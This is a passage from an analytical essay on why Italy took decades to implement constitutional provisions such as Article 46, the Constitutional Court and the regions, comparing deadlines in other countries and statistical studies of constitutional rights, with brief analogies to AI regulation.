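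Article 46 had almost no legal effect for most of the next 77 years. Zoppoli finds only one mention of it in the Constitutional Court's case law, in 1984. Italian workers gained rights to information and consultation, but Gentile attributes these largely to European directives rather than to the article.

CISL, a union confederation with Catholic roots, revived Article 46 by collecting over 400,000 signatures for a bill. Parliament approved it on 14 May 2025, and it took effect on 10 June. The law's first article states that it implements Article 46. CISL called the law a milestone in the history of Italian labour, and the labour minister called it historic.

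The final law differs considerably from CISL's bill. The bill reserved at least a fifth of the seats on supervisory boards for workers, in companies that have such boards. Under the law, a company's statutes "may" provide for one or more workers' representatives if collective agreements regulate the matter. The law also makes consultation of workers optional, where the bill had made it compulsory. The bill required companies with public shareholders to appoint at least one director to represent workers, the only case in which it made a role in management compulsory. Italy had 8,250 organisations with a public stake in 2022, employing about 879,000 people. The lower house deleted this requirement. Members of the majority argued that compulsion did not fit a bill based on voluntary participation, while opposition senators suspected that the government did not want worker directors to complicate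 privatisations.

A few firm rules remain. Workers' representatives on company boards and joint committees must receive at least ten hours of training a year. For 2025 only, the maximum amount taxed at a reduced flat rate rose from 3,000 to 5,000 euros per worker if a company distributed at least a tenth of its profits to employees under a collective agreement. A new national commission monitors participation, but it cannot issue binding decisions or order a company to correct anything.

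Gentile finds it hard to say that the law carries out Article 46. Most of its tools already existed, nearly all of them depend on the employer's consent, and it leaves out publicly owned companies, banks and essential services. It also gives unions a surprisingly small role, considering that a union wrote the bill. Zoppoli calls it an "apparent" law and denies that its sections on profit-sharing, employee shares and joint committees implement the article, because they give no role to a body able to represent workers collectively. The labour lawyer Pietro Ichino, whom Gentile quotes, says the law's only merit is that it put the subject back on the agenda.

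There is a case for the law. Article 46 leaves the "ways" and "limits" of the right to legislation, so parliament was free to choose a mild version. The employers' confederation Confindustria welcomed the law because it stayed voluntary, and firms may cooperate better with a scheme they have chosen. The labour lawyer Tiziano Treu thinks its effect will depend on whether unions and employers take it up, but they could already set up participation plans without it. At the end of 2024 the labour ministry counted 1,721 such plans among 18,963 company and local agreements on file. If the number of plans rises sharply in the next few years, the critics will have been too harsh. Zoppoli suggests that judges could also strengthen the law by reading it in light of the constitution and requiring any agreement under it to come from unions with proven support among the workers covered.

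A worker whose company has no seat for employees on its board cannot use Law 76/2025 to obtain one. The table of lags still has to show Article 46 as implemented by a law after 77 years. The median lag would be 22 years even if Article 46 were counted as still waiting, so it doesn't distinguish the two cases. Any count of AI statutes would risk hiding the same difference, since a law can cite a principle in its opening article and then leave compliance to the companies.

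### Living under the older law

According to Cartabia, the texts that passed intact from fascism to the republic included the criminal and civil codes, the codes of procedure, the basic administrative laws, military legislation and the law on the judiciary. Much of this was ordinary technical law, and the criminal and civil codes are still in force in amended form. There was continuity in personnel too. Gaetano Azzariti, president of the Constitutional Court from 1957 to 1961, had presided over the fascist "Race Tribunal".

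Parliament could end some of the old rules just by repealing them, with no new institution and hardly any money. One was a 1939 law against migration to the cities, which barred people from moving their official residence to a large or industrial town unless they had work there. The public employment offices, however, registered only residents. Article 16 of the constitution lets every citizen live anywhere in the country, yet throughout the 1950s southern labourers who moved to Turin, Milan or Rome could end up unregistered, unable to get a regular job without residence or residence without a job. Many worked off the books for less pay. Parliament repealed the law in February 1961, thirteen years after Article 16 took effect.

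The judiciary law of 1941 admitted only men as judges. Article 51 of the constitution opens public office to both sexes on equal terms, but it also refers to requirements set by law, and Provision VII kept the existing rules on the judiciary until parliament replaced them. For fifteen years after the constitution took effect, a woman could teach law or argue a case in court but could not sit the examination to become a judge. A law of February 1963 ended the exclusion, and the first eight women took up their posts in 1965.

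The Criminal Code of 1930 punished a wife with up to a year in prison for a single act of adultery, but punished a husband only if he kept a mistress in the family home or openly elsewhere. In 1954 the police arrested Giulia Occhini, who had left her husband for the cyclist Fausto Coppi, and she spent several days in prison. The following year a court gave her a suspended sentence of three months, and Coppi two months as her accomplice. The Constitutional Court upheld the rule in 1961 but annulled it in December 1968, almost twenty-one years after the constitution declared husbands and wives equal.

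## Why Italy delayed: the explanations tested

In 1953 Piero Calamandrei, the jurist who had called the constitution a promised revolution, published three short articles under the title "Majority obstruction". He accused the governing parties of stalling the constitution they had helped to write. Obstruction is normally a minority's tactic, using long speeches and many amendments because it lacks the votes to win, but these parties had the votes.

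### The charge of obstruction

De Siervo (2008), in *L'istituzione della Corte costituzionale in Italia*, quotes Calamandrei's central accusation that the supposed technical difficulties, more urgent bills, further studies and second thoughts were all part of a single strategy of delay. De Nardi and Mura (2023), in *Etapas y criticidades del desarrollo constitucional italiano republicano*, add that he accused the majority of telling Italians that the constitution could wait but the fight against communism could not. In his view, the majority stalled because a constitutional court, an independent council for judges, referendums and regions would each limit whoever governed, which after 1948 meant the Christian Democrats and their allies.

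The behaviour of the two largest parties supports him. In the Constituent Assembly, the Communist leader Palmiro Togliatti called a constitutional court an extravagance that would put a few distinguished citizens above parliament. The Christian Democrat Giorgio La Pira thought the new system needed one as a building needs a roof. In April 1948 the Christian Democrats won more than 48.5% of the vote, and it became clear that the Communists would stay out of government for a long time. According to Cartabia, the Communists then became the court's main supporters, and the Christian Democrats, who had pushed for it, began to hesitate.

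The constitution had not changed between the two debates, but by the second everyone knew whose laws the court would review. In 1949 the jurist Costantino Mortati wrote of irritation in some ruling circles at having to set up a body that might have seemed useful if the far left had won.

Even so, the court is a weaker example of obstruction than Calamandrei made it. The government introduced its bill in July 1948, less than three months after the election. The bill had 45 articles, and by March 1953 it had grown into two laws with 68 between them. De Siervo, who was a judge of the court when he wrote, finds serious disagreement about what kind of body it should be, and points out that even the ordinary law passed the Chamber of Deputies with almost 90% of the votes. There were practical problems too. According to Simoncini (2006), in *L'istituzione della Corte costituzionale e la sua affermazione*,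 one of the two laws was the first to go through the constitution's special amendment procedure, and the Chamber had to change its own rules, which dated from the 1920s. Both writers follow the constitutional lawyer Livio Paladin, who held that the quarrels were genuine and divided the majority itself. (Simoncini still finds obstruction a convincing explanation for many of the other delays.)

A large final vote is weak evidence about the years before it, though, and some deputies did try to make the court less independent. The president of the republic appoints five of its fifteen judges. Carlassare (2005), in *Strutture di governo e strutture di garanzia nell'attuazione della Costituzione*, recalls that the Chamber passed an amendment requiring a government proposal for each of these appointments, which would have tied a third of the court to the governing majority. The Senate removed the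 amendment.

Disagreement about the court's design may explain much of the first five years of delay, but it cannot explain the next thirty-two months, which are harder to defend. By March 1953 the laws were finished, and parliament only had to elect its own five judges by a three-fifths majority. It took until 30 November 1955 to do so. The Christian Democrats refused to accept Communists or people close to them, and some said they would sooner vote for the monarchists' candidates.

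### The Cold War and the Communists

The refusal to vote for Communist candidates fits a second explanation, the Cold War, at least as well. Italy belonged to the Western alliance and had the strongest communist party in the West. *Retracing Some "Footsteps" on the Road of the Italian Republican Constitution* (Illari, 2019) describes the 1948 election as a clash between supporters of the two world blocs, followed by a "freezing" of the constitution because the centrist majority did not want to give the left further advantages. On this account, the Christian Democrats were protecting their own freedom of action, but they also believed they were keeping a party loyal to Moscow away from state power.

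The regions are the strongest evidence that the governing parties delayed out of fear of the opposition. De Nardi and Mura explain that these parties feared the regions would become strongholds of the Communists, who already ran a number of cities and towns. The small Liberal Party joined Christian Democrat governments only if those governments declared their opposition to regions. The fear of Communist strongholds proved well founded in 1970, when the ordinary regions finally voted and left-wing coalitions took power in Emilia-Romagna, Tuscany and Umbria. The Communists could also win provincial councils, which were elected in 1951, but provinces could not pass laws.

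The Cold War explains much less where delay did nothing to keep the Communists out of power. Article 95 of the constitution requires a law on the prime minister's office, but parliament didn't pass one until 1988. Until then governments relied on a decree of 1901. Carlassare notes that, on the accepted reading, a prime minister could not even propose dismissing a minister who had broken with the cabinet's policy. Ministers also went on issuing regulations much as they had before the constitution. Carlassare's explanation is that those in power preferred not to limit themselves, which is close to Calamandrei's charge but has little to do with the Cold War.

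The delay in health care is also hard to explain by the Cold War alone. A national service threatened private providers who earned a lot from the existing system, and De Nardi and Mura report that many of them had links to the Church or to religious orders. The Christian Democrats depended on Catholic support. Politicians in several parties also had reasonable concerns about the cost.

### Open wording

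Calamandrei had also warned about the text itself. Covili's *I diritti sociali nella concezione storico-giuridica di Piero Calamandrei* recounts that in March 1947 he told the Constituent Assembly its draft was so ambiguous that conservatives, liberals and progressives could each read it to their own advantage. He wanted to move the social rights into a preamble, to present them openly as aims for future legislation. His warning suggests a serious explanation for the delays. Parliament cannot carry out a promise until it agrees on what the promise means, and the parties had been able to agree on the text because they postponed the argument over its meaning.

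However, vague wording does not seem to be the main cause, because precise provisions were also slow to become law. Article 104 sets out who sits on the judges' council, who elects them and for how long, yet the council still took ten years. Article 75 sets the number of signatures for a referendum at 500,000 and lists the kinds of law that voters cannot repeal, but Italians waited twenty-two years for the statute. Italy also missed a firm deadline for the regions, and Article 39, which describes union registration in some detail, still has no law.

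The Constitutional Court is a less clean test than it seems, because the constitution specifies the number of judges and who chooses them but little about how the court should work. Simoncini lists this brevity as one reason the two laws passed slowly.

The test also does not fully rule out vague wording as a cause. Parliament took more than thirty years to pass a law on each of health care, workers' participation and the limits on strikes, and the constitution leaves nearly everything about all three to the legislature. Loose wording probably did not create the wish to delay, but it made delay easier to excuse. By 1955 Calamandrei blamed both the bad faith of successive governments and the compromise on which the constitution rested.

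### Judges and officials from the old regime

The last explanation concerns officials and academics rather than the political parties. The people who ran the ministries and the courts had learned their work under fascism, and most of them stayed in their posts. Cartabia quotes a historian's view that their mindset carried over too. Leading academics were hardly more welcoming. In 1951 Vittorio Emanuele Orlando, perhaps the most eminent public lawyer in Italy, called the future Constitutional Court dangerous, and Arturo Carlo Jemolo thought the old constitution of 1848 a much more serious document than the new one. Simoncini records that, even after the court's first judgment, the state's lawyers went on arguing until 1960 that it could not review laws older than the constitution.

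This explanation accounts well for delays that judges controlled, such as the one over free expression, where the Court of Cassation had declined to apply the article. It explains missing statutes less well, because parliament passes those. It also does not match the timing. If an old generation had been the main obstacle, laws should have come a little faster each year as its members retired, but Italy passed many of them in two bursts.

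A career under fascism did not reliably predict someone's later conduct either. *La continuità tra regime fascista e avvento della Costituzione repubblicana* (D'Amico, 2019) traces Mortati's path from ideologist of the regime to father of the constitution. Gaetano Azzariti, who had headed the race tribunal, became president of the Constitutional Court and explained to journalists why the court stood outside the three traditional powers of the state.

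Ministry staff gave the reform no support, and self-interest may explain this better than their education does. They knew that regions would take over part of their work and influence, and officials trained in a democracy might have withheld support for the same reason.

### Weak governments and the laws of 1970

Paladin, whose work Carlassare cites, noticed that Italy implemented its constitution mainly during two parliaments, 1953–58 and 1968–72, and that both periods were markedly unstable. Governments did least when they were strongest, under Alcide De Gasperi between 1948 and 1953. This counts against the most charitable explanation for the delays, that Italian governments were too weak to do better.

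The dates of the best-known laws support Paladin. Of the ten well-known provisions that eventually got an enabling law, five got it during these two parliaments, which together lasted about nine years out of seventy-seven. The law on the Constitutional Court passed slightly too early to be included, but the court's first judges took office in 1955, during one of the two parliaments.

A government without a safe majority is less able to ignore a troublesome promise, because it needs votes from people who want the promise kept. The governing parties had expected a large majority in 1953 from a new electoral law that rewarded any coalition with more than half the votes, but they fell just short of that threshold. Illari argues that this made agreements with the left possible. By November 1955 the Christian Democrats feared that the deadlock over the court would bring down Antonio Segni's government,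 and they came to terms with the Communists. Parliament then elected the last three judges, a Christian Democrat, a Liberal and an independent of the left.

The first burst is hard to interpret because other things had also changed by then. International tension had eased somewhat. The new president of the republic, Giovanni Gronchi, came from a minority faction of the Christian Democrats and had used his inaugural speech in May 1955 to press for the constitution's completion.

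The causes of the second burst are easier to separate, because the three big laws of May 1970 had different origins. Divorce was a major reason for the referendum law. A bill to legalise divorce was going through parliament with the support of opposition parties and the Christian Democrats' own non-Catholic allies. The Christian Democrats were going to lose that vote, but a referendum would let them appeal to the voters. A check on parliament that they had done without for two decades now looked attractive to them.

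The Christian Democrats' hope of repealing divorce is enough to explain why they stopped resisting the referendum law. Some accounts of the period describe a bargain, in which the party let the divorce bill through in exchange for the referendum law. The order of events is compatible with that, since the referendum law passed in May 1970 and the divorce law on 1 December, but Carlassare and De Nardi and Mura establish only the motive and document no explicit deal. The party miscalculated. In the May 1974 referendum, almost 88% of voters took part, and, as Fondazione Feltrinelli's *1974-2024* (2024) records, 59.1% of them chose to keep divorce.

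For the regions, a change of coalition partners mattered more. In December 1963 the Christian Democrats brought the Socialists, who wanted regions, into the government, while the Liberals were in opposition. That removed the Liberals' veto, but the ordinary regions still took more than six years to arrive, so the new coalition cannot fully explain the timing. The Workers' Statute followed the great strikes of autumn 1969. The three laws arrived together, but voters' anger about divorce, the Socialists' entry into government and the strikes were separate causes.

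### The case for going slowly

Cartabia offers a more generous explanation than bad faith. The 1946 referendum abolished the monarchy by only about 12.7 million votes to 10.7 million, and most of the monarchist vote came from the south. A constitution that one side imposed quickly might not have held such a divided country together. Cartabia argues that the new republic succeeded because it changed gradually and included everyone, and compares it with South Africa and with Tunisia after 2011, where agreements between opponents were also important. The constitutional lawyer Enzo Cheli, whom Brunelli and Cazzetta (2013) cite in *Dalla Costituzione "inattuata" alla Costituzione "inattuale"?*, goes further, arguing that the slow and laborious process itself helped the constitution take root in society.

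The volume also contains the opposite view, from a later work by Carlassare, that a body set up late enters a system that already operates without it, and that this changes what the body becomes. The judges' council is a fair example. Under the constitution, it was supposed to free judges from the government, but the law of 1958 reduced its role and preserved much of the justice minister's influence.

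Cartabia's case is convincing about the drafting but less so about the delay. Bringing the Communists and the Christian Democrats into one agreement gave both a reason to defend it later, but that does not show that the agreement needed another twenty-two years before anyone could vote in a referendum. Cartabia does not defend parliament's record, and thinks the constitution would have remained distorted or at best incomplete if everything had depended on parliament. Cheli's point is harder to test because we cannot observe what would have happened if Italy had moved faster.

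### What one country can show

An advantage of comparing provisions within Italy is that they all followed the same war and depended on the same parliament, so neither can explain why one provision took five years and another seventy-seven. The comparison is useful for ruling out overstated explanations, such as the claim that vagueness was the main cause of delay.

The evidence is much less useful for weighing the causes that remain. Between 1948 and 1953 the same party led the government, opposed the Communists and relied on the Church, so nearly every act of delay fits several motives. The sample is also small, with only a dozen or so important provisions and two bursts of lawmaking. Some of the witnesses had a stake in the matter. Calamandrei was an active politician, and De Siervo was defending the origins of his own court.

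At least one case doesn't fit the general pattern. CNEL, the advisory council on the economy and labour, can propose bills but cannot stop anyone from acting, so it should have been easy to create. But it took nine years, four more than the law on the Constitutional Court. Some promises probably waited because nobody cared enough. Illari adds that Italy had to rebuild, and the priest and politician Luigi Sturzo complained in 1958 that parliament spent its time on thousands of small laws for particular people and groups.

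With those reservations, one pattern explains more of the record than any other. Parliament was slowest, or needed an unusual push, where a law would limit the governing parties or those they relied on, whether coalition partners, ministry officials or Church-linked clinics. The law on strikes may also fit this pattern, since it restricted unions and every large party had union allies.

If AI policy follows the same pattern, delay would probably be longest where a rule constrains the people who must pass it or those they depend on. A ban on faking intimate images of private people would probably come early because it burdens few powerful interests. Limits on a government's own use of AI in policing or defence would probably come late. So would a duty to prove that a model can be shut down, in countries that rely on the model's developer for investment or military technology. The events of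 1955 and 1970 suggest that such delays can end suddenly when a government needs the votes of people who want the rule or finds a use for it. If a country imposed such a rule on its largest developers early, while its government was secure and had nothing to gain from the rule, that would be good evidence against this prediction.

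## Other constitutions: deadlines, courts and cross-country statistics

Italy's constitution was typical in leaving some matters to later law. Ginsburg and Dixon (2011), in *Deciding not to decide*, checked 981 national constitutions for 120 matters that a text might leave to the legislature, such as who may vote and when judges retire. About 59% left at least one. Those that did left almost four on average, and El Salvador's 1944 constitution left eighteen. The average number of matters left to later law rose from 1.6 in constitutions from before 1919 to 3.5 in those since the Second World War.

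These counts cover only the drafting, not when the later laws were passed, so there is no worldwide figure to compare with Italy's median of 22 years. The matters most often deferred are also more routine than the famous Italian ones. Citizenship comes first, in a quarter of the constitutions that defer anything, followed by the qualifications of legislators. A state can usually keep using its existing rules on such matters, but voters in Tuscany had no earlier regional council that could continue in the meantime.

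### Why drafters postpone decisions

According to Ginsburg and Dixon, constitution drafters defer decisions because of two kinds of cost. Decision costs are the time and goodwill that rivals use up in reaching agreement. Error costs come from settling a question too early and getting it wrong. In Taiwan in the 1990s, for example, the opposition Democratic Progressive Party pressed for constitutional limits on the president because it expected to do better in parliamentary elections. In 2000 it won the presidency and had to govern under those limits.

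South Africa's two main parties had disagreed about how far the constitution should protect existing landowners, and by 1996 there were also fears that a badly designed land reform would damage food supplies and exports. The drafters left the details of redistribution to legislation, so later governments could change who received land grants without amending the constitution.

Constitutions that leave more matters to later law also seem to last longer. In Ginsburg and Dixon's model, each additional matter deferred is associated with an about 5% lower risk of replacement in any given year. Deferral may not be the cause, since drafters who expect a constitution to last have more reason to leave things open.

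A law that a constitution calls for may never pass. Afghanistan's 1964 constitution allowed political parties, but the law they needed never passed, and Ginsburg and Dixon connect this with the deadlock that preceded the 1973 coup. By one count, Brazil's 1988 constitution required 314 new laws and 56 complementary acts, and no party has won a majority in Congress since. One of the missing laws was to regulate strikes by public servants, and in 2007 Brazil's Supreme Court applied the private-sector strike law to them instead.

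Most of these failures happened because legislatures were overloaded or divided. But Italy's parliament delayed most when its majority was secure, so more time or fewer tasks would not have helped much, and someone would have had to put pressure on it to act.

### What happened when the time ran out

Constitutions and courts have tried to do that in several ways. The table compares five cases, one of which comes from the treaty that founded the European Economic Community (EEC). Like a constitution, that treaty outranks national statutes.

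| Text and start date | What it required | Deadline | Consequence of missing it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, February 1997 | Laws on access to information and fair administration | February 2000 | The clauses calling for the laws would lapse | Both laws signed in the last days |
| Germany, May 1949 | A law giving children born outside marriage equal opportunities | None until 1969, then the end of that parliamentary term | Judges would apply the principle themselves | Law of August 1969 |
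| EEC treaty, January 1958 | Equal pay for men and women | End of 1961 | None stated | Enforceable in court from April 1976 |
| India, January 1950 | Free, compulsory schooling up to age 14 | January 1960 | None | Law of 2009, in force from April 2010 |
| Kenya, August 2010 | A law to keep either gender below two-thirds of parliament's seats | August 2015, later August 2016 | Dissolution of parliament | No law by June 2026 |

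South Africa's constitution gives people rights to access information and to receive fair decisions from officials. Both rights needed an Act of parliament. The transitional rules, in ICT Policy Africa's *Schedule 6*, used narrower wording in the meantime. People could demand state information only if they needed it to exercise or protect a right, but officials already had to give written reasons for decisions that affected someone's rights or interests.

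If parliament missed the three-year deadline, the clauses that called for the two Acts would lapse. Parliament still had a reason to meet it, because the same clauses allowed it to lighten the burden on the state, for instance with fees and time limits. Without them, people could probably have enforced the full rights against the government in court, with no statute to soften them. The president signed the information Act on 2 February 2000 and the administrative justice Act on 3 February. Most of the information Act took effect in March 2001, and most of the administrative justice Act in November 2000.

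The lapse clause may have made no difference. Laws on discrimination and on public procurement had the same three-year deadline without any such clause, and the president signed both on 2 February too. The governing African National Congress held almost two-thirds of the seats and wanted all four laws. The rush in the final week does suggest that the deadline mattered. The constitution required other laws only within a "reasonable period", according to ICT Policy Africa. Parliament took until 2004 to pass one on land tenure in the former homelands, and the Constitutional Court struck it down in 2010 before it had come into operation.

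Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, gave men and women equal rights in 1949 but let conflicting older law stand until 31 March 1953 at the latest. Parliament missed that deadline, and the conflicting rules of family law lapsed. In December 1953, the Constitutional Court confirmed that judges should apply equality directly, which they did until a new Act took effect in July 1958.

The Basic Law also required parliament to legislate for children born outside marriage, but set no date. Twenty years later, the Civil Code still treated such a child and its father as unrelated, so the child had no automatic share of his estate. On 29 January 1969, the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament had until the end of its current term, that autumn. After that, judges would apply the constitutional principle as far as they could, even where it conflicted with the Civil Code. The new law is dated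 19 August 1969.

The reform began before the court's ruling, when the government sent parliament a bill in 1967. But German bills expire at the end of the parliamentary term, and the ruling made it politically much harder to let this one expire. Parliament met the deadline with a compromise. If the father left a widow or children from his marriage, a child born outside it received a sum of money instead of a share in the estate. Children born outside marriage before July 1949 still received nothing.

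The European Court of Justice heard an equal pay claim from Gabrielle Defrenne, an air hostess with the Belgian airline Sabena. Sabena paid male cabin stewards more for the same work, and she claimed the difference for 1963 to 1966, which came to 12,716 Belgian francs. Article 119 of the EEC treaty required every member state to ensure equal pay by the end of 1961, but just before that date the governments agreed among themselves to take until the end of 1964.

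In *Defrenne v Sabena* (8 April 1976), the court held that such an agreement could not alter the treaty. National judges had to apply Article 119, even against a private employer. The court limited this to discrimination that a judge can recognise without further legislation, as when a man and a woman do the same job in the same firm for different pay. Less visible inequalities, such as those between whole industries, might still need more detailed laws.

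Britain and Ireland had warned the court about the cost of back pay. The court ruled that nobody could claim back pay for periods before the judgment unless they had already started a case. Employers who had underpaid women for fourteen years after the deadline could mostly keep the money, so they profited from the delay.

India's Article 45 said that the state "shall endeavour" to provide free and compulsory education within ten years. Article 37 bars courts from enforcing the part of the constitution that contained this provision, so parents could not sue when the deadline passed in January 1960. In 1993 the Supreme Court held that the right to life includes a right to schooling up to age fourteen, and noted that more than four times the ten-year period had passed.

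Parliament made schooling an explicit fundamental right in 2002, but again left how to provide it to a later law. The government brought the amendment and that law into force together on 1 April 2010, sixty years after the constitution took effect and fifty years after the deadline.

### Kenya's gender rule

Kenya has the harshest penalty in the table for missed deadlines. The schedule in ICT Policy Africa's *Constitution of Kenya, 2010* (2010) lists the laws that parliament must pass and the deadline for each, from one year for citizenship to five for community land. Parliament can extend a deadline once, by up to a year, if two-thirds of the National Assembly agree and the Speaker certifies exceptional circumstances.

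After that, according to the text from the Kenya Law Reform Commission, anyone may petition the High Court, which can order parliament to act within a fixed time. If parliament still fails, the chief justice must advise the president to dissolve it, and the president must do so. The next parliament must then pass the law within the original time limit, which starts again.

Much of the schedule went fairly well. The president signed the citizenship law on 27 August 2011, exactly a year after the constitution took effect, and the community land law on 31 August 2016, four days after its extended deadline.

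Article 27 of Kenya's constitution requires measures to ensure that no more than two-thirds of the members of any elected or appointed body are of the same gender. Before the 2013 election, the Attorney General asked the Supreme Court whether this rule already applied to parliament. The majority in *Advisory Opinion Reference No. 2 of 2012* (2012) held that the rule could take effect gradually, through a law due by 27 August 2015. Chief Justice Willy Mutunga dissented and would have applied it at once. Italian judges had argued over much the same question in 1950.

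In 2015, according to The Standard's *MPs escape the sack over gender rule*, a High Court judge set a 40-day limit for the bill, and parliament gave itself another year. It missed both deadlines. In March 2017 another judge allowed 60 days and said that any Kenyan could ask the chief justice to seek a dissolution if parliament failed again. Parliament voted several times on bills to create extra seats for women, but these would have amended the constitution and never got the required two-thirds majority.

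In September 2020 Chief Justice David Maraga advised President Uhuru Kenyatta to dissolve parliament. The High Court suspended the advice within days. Kenyatta did not act on it, and parliament sat until its term ended in 2022. Women won less than a quarter of the seats in the next National Assembly.

On 5 June 2026, five High Court judges quashed Maraga's advice as premature because the earlier court orders had not reached parliament and the Attorney General in the way the constitution requires (Gichigi, 2026). They also held that such orders do not expire with a parliamentary term, so the members elected in 2022 inherited the duty (People Daily, 2026). Legalbrief's *Court clarifies CJ's advisory on Parliament's dissolution* (2026) suggests that the ruling makes further delay riskier for parliament, since a chief justice now knows which steps to follow. That may be right, but no member had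 yet lost a seat over the rule after ten years of missed court deadlines.

The Katiba Institute (2026), a Kenyan group that brings constitutional cases, reports a second ruling on 30 June. Three judges in Malindi found President William Ruto's cabinet in breach of the same rule and gave him until 28 October to correct it. He could comply by appointing more women, without a new law or a vote by members of parliament whose seats were at stake.

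### What makes a deadline work

A deadline works when missing it triggers something the legislature wants to avoid. In Germany in 1969, judges would have made family law themselves if the legislature had not passed a statute, and politicians had seen what that was like after 1953. In India, missing the deadline simply left things as they were, as it did when Italy missed its deadlines for regional elections.

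The severity of a consequence seems to matter less than whether it takes effect automatically. The German rules of 1953 stopped applying on a set date. Kenya's penalty needed a citizen to sue, a judge to make an order, a chief justice to give advice and a president to dissolve a parliament he worked with. Any of them could hesitate, and they understandably did, because dissolving a whole parliament over one overdue law is drastic. Kenyan members also had unusually much to lose by obeying, because they would have had to change the system that elected them.

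A parliament may miss a deadline even when the constitution sets a good consequence for missing it, as Germany's did in 1953. German wives could still rely on equality in court while parliament debated the law. Indian parents gained less from the 1993 ruling because a court cannot provide classrooms.

Ginsburg and Dixon recommend another protection, an interim rule that applies until the legislature acts. Australia's constitution of 1901 used each state's existing voting rules until the federal parliament made its own, so Australians could elect that parliament within three months. An interim rule protects people from a gap in the law, but it may also remove the pressure to legislate unless, as in South Africa, something less welcome follows when it ends.

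Five well-known cases can't prove any of this, partly because South Africa's majority wanted its laws anyway and Germany already had a bill. But the cases are consistent with the Italian evidence that a deadline alone achieves little against a government that prefers to wait.

AI legislation could borrow the method. A statute might give a regulator two years to publish a test of whether developers can shut a system down, and require developers to meet a strict general duty until the test exists. Companies that wanted clearer rules would then have a reason to press for the test. Missing a deadline in Italy's 2025 AI law would have a weaker effect, because it would only end the government's power to issue the relevant decrees.

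### Whether written rights change practice on average

Statistical studies approach the question from the other end. They compare many countries and ask whether life differs after a right enters the constitution.

The effect of putting a political right in a constitution seems to depend on who holds the right. *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?* (Chilton and Versteeg 2016) tested six such rights in 186 countries. Governments respected the rights to form unions and political parties better where the constitution contained them, but this was not true of freedom of expression or freedom of movement. Chilton and Versteeg argue that a union or party has members, money and a reason to fight for its own right. Linos, reviewing their 2020 book, calls such groups built-in advocates, which a right against torture or a right to education lacks.

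Italy's Article 46 fits this fairly well, since the law implementing it passed only after a union confederation campaigned for one. But that law is weak, which shows that an organised advocate can get a statute passed even as most of its content is lost.

Social rights look less effective. By 2012, 81% of constitutions contained a right to education and 71% a right to health care. In *Rights without Resources*, Chilton and Versteeg (2017) asked whether countries with these constitutional rights spent more on schools and health. Their education data covered up to 178 countries from 1970 to 2012, and their health data covered up to 182 from 1995 to 2012.

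For each right, Chilton and Versteeg matched each year in a country that had it with a year in a similar country that did not. They matched on wealth, age structure, democracy, war and how likely the country was to adopt the right, judging by the rest of its constitution. This left 270 pairs for education and 443 for health. In the draft of the study, they estimate that the right to education raised spending by 0.03% of national income and the right to health by 0.02%. Neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero, and both are far below half a percentage point, which they had set as the smallest meaningful change.

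The estimates provide stronger evidence against a sudden jump than against a slow rise. The model controls for the previous year's spending, so 0.03% is roughly the effect within one year. Repeated every year, it would eventually add up to almost half a percentage point. The margin of error is too wide to tell whether this happens, and a simpler test without that control also found no increase in education spending.

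Rosevear (2017), in *Realizing Social Rights*, came to a different conclusion for health. Using data on 195 countries from 2000 to 2015, he found moderately strong evidence that a right to health raises public spending on health, but mixed evidence on people's health itself. *Rights without Resources* covers an earlier period and uses different methods, so it is hard to reconcile the two results.

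Bjørnskov and Mchangama (2013), in *Do Social Rights Affect Social Outcomes?*, examined social outcomes rather than budgets. They followed up to 160 countries from 1960 to 2010 and compared each with its own earlier trend. Rights to education, health and social security brought no robust gains in schooling, life expectancy or income equality. An apparent improvement in vaccination rates disappeared when they left out a single country, such as El Salvador or Djibouti.

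Within five years of adopting a right to education, they found, countries had less schooling than their trend predicted. They suggest that a sudden duty to admit more pupils spreads teachers and money too thinly. They also found that inflation rose after countries introduced social rights in general. The published version, Bjørnskov and Mchangama (2019), also reports damage to civil rights.

The finding on schooling is hard to accept as it stands. The main measure is the average number of years people over 25 have spent at school. A six-year-old who benefits from a new right, or suffers from an overcrowded classroom, will not enter that average for almost two decades, so a fall within five years probably has some other cause.

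Long lists of rights may themselves weaken governments' respect for human rights. In *The Problem of Constitutional Rights Inflation*, Chilton and Versteeg (2025) counted how many of 102 possible rights each constitution contained, in up to 198 countries between 1946 and 2018, and compared the totals with a score for how well governments respect human rights in practice. Among 96 newly adopted constitutions, the quarter with the most rights were followed by scores about a third of a standard deviation lower than those that followed the rest.

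Their explanation is that a government with dozens of constitutional duties can choose among them and use one right as an excuse to violate another. In Russia, whose 1993 constitution is among those with the most rights, Vladimir Putin's government invoked the protection of children and the family to justify restricting free speech. Few people seem to expect this. Chilton and Versteeg surveyed more than 4,000 Chileans before the 2022 referendum on a draft constitution with one of the world's longest lists of rights. Most intended to reject the draft, yet respondents thought that more rights were better.

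### Cause, effect and the cases behind the averages

All these studies share the problem that countries do not adopt rights at random. In Bjørnskov and Mchangama's data, adults had 8.8 years of schooling on average in countries without a right to education and 7.4 in countries with one. This gap does not show that the right reduced schooling, because countries with none of the three social rights were also about 68% richer, and richer countries have more schools.

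Matching removes differences that researchers can measure, and comparing a country with its own past removes differences that stay constant, such as geography. Neither method deals well with other changes that happen at the same time as a constitutional change, which often follows a war or the fall of a regime. Bjørnskov and Mchangama record social rights as enforceable in Lithuania from 1992 and in Russia from 1993, when prices in both countries were rising extremely fast because the Soviet economy had collapsed. Their finding on inflation may partly reflect such cases, and they tested it by leaving out one country at a time, which would not reveal the influence of a whole group of former Soviet republics.

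The usual remedy is to find something that makes a country more likely to adopt a right but doesn't otherwise affect schools or hospitals. Bjørnskov and Mchangama looked for one and found none. Chilton and Versteeg likewise say they cannot definitively establish that longer lists of rights cause worse protection. The worse protection could instead come from governments that readily agree to long lists of rights they already intend to ignore.

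The cross-country averages therefore suggest that writing down a social right changes little, while South Africa and Germany seem to show constitutional promises turning into law. The two kinds of evidence differ partly because they measure different things. A law on access to government files, for example, can fulfil a constitutional promise but has no visible effect on health spending or life expectancy. The cases are also a biased sample, because lawyers remember the rulings that worked.

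The dates these studies use may explain more. They generally count a right from when it enters the constitution, but Italy's experience shows that the enabling law can come much later. Bjørnskov and Mchangama date Italy's right to health from 1947, before their data begin. Parliament created the national health service in 1978, in the middle of their period, but they record no change in Italy that year. They date India's right to education from the 2002 amendment, although the Supreme Court had recognised the right in 1993 and the amendment took effect only in 2010.

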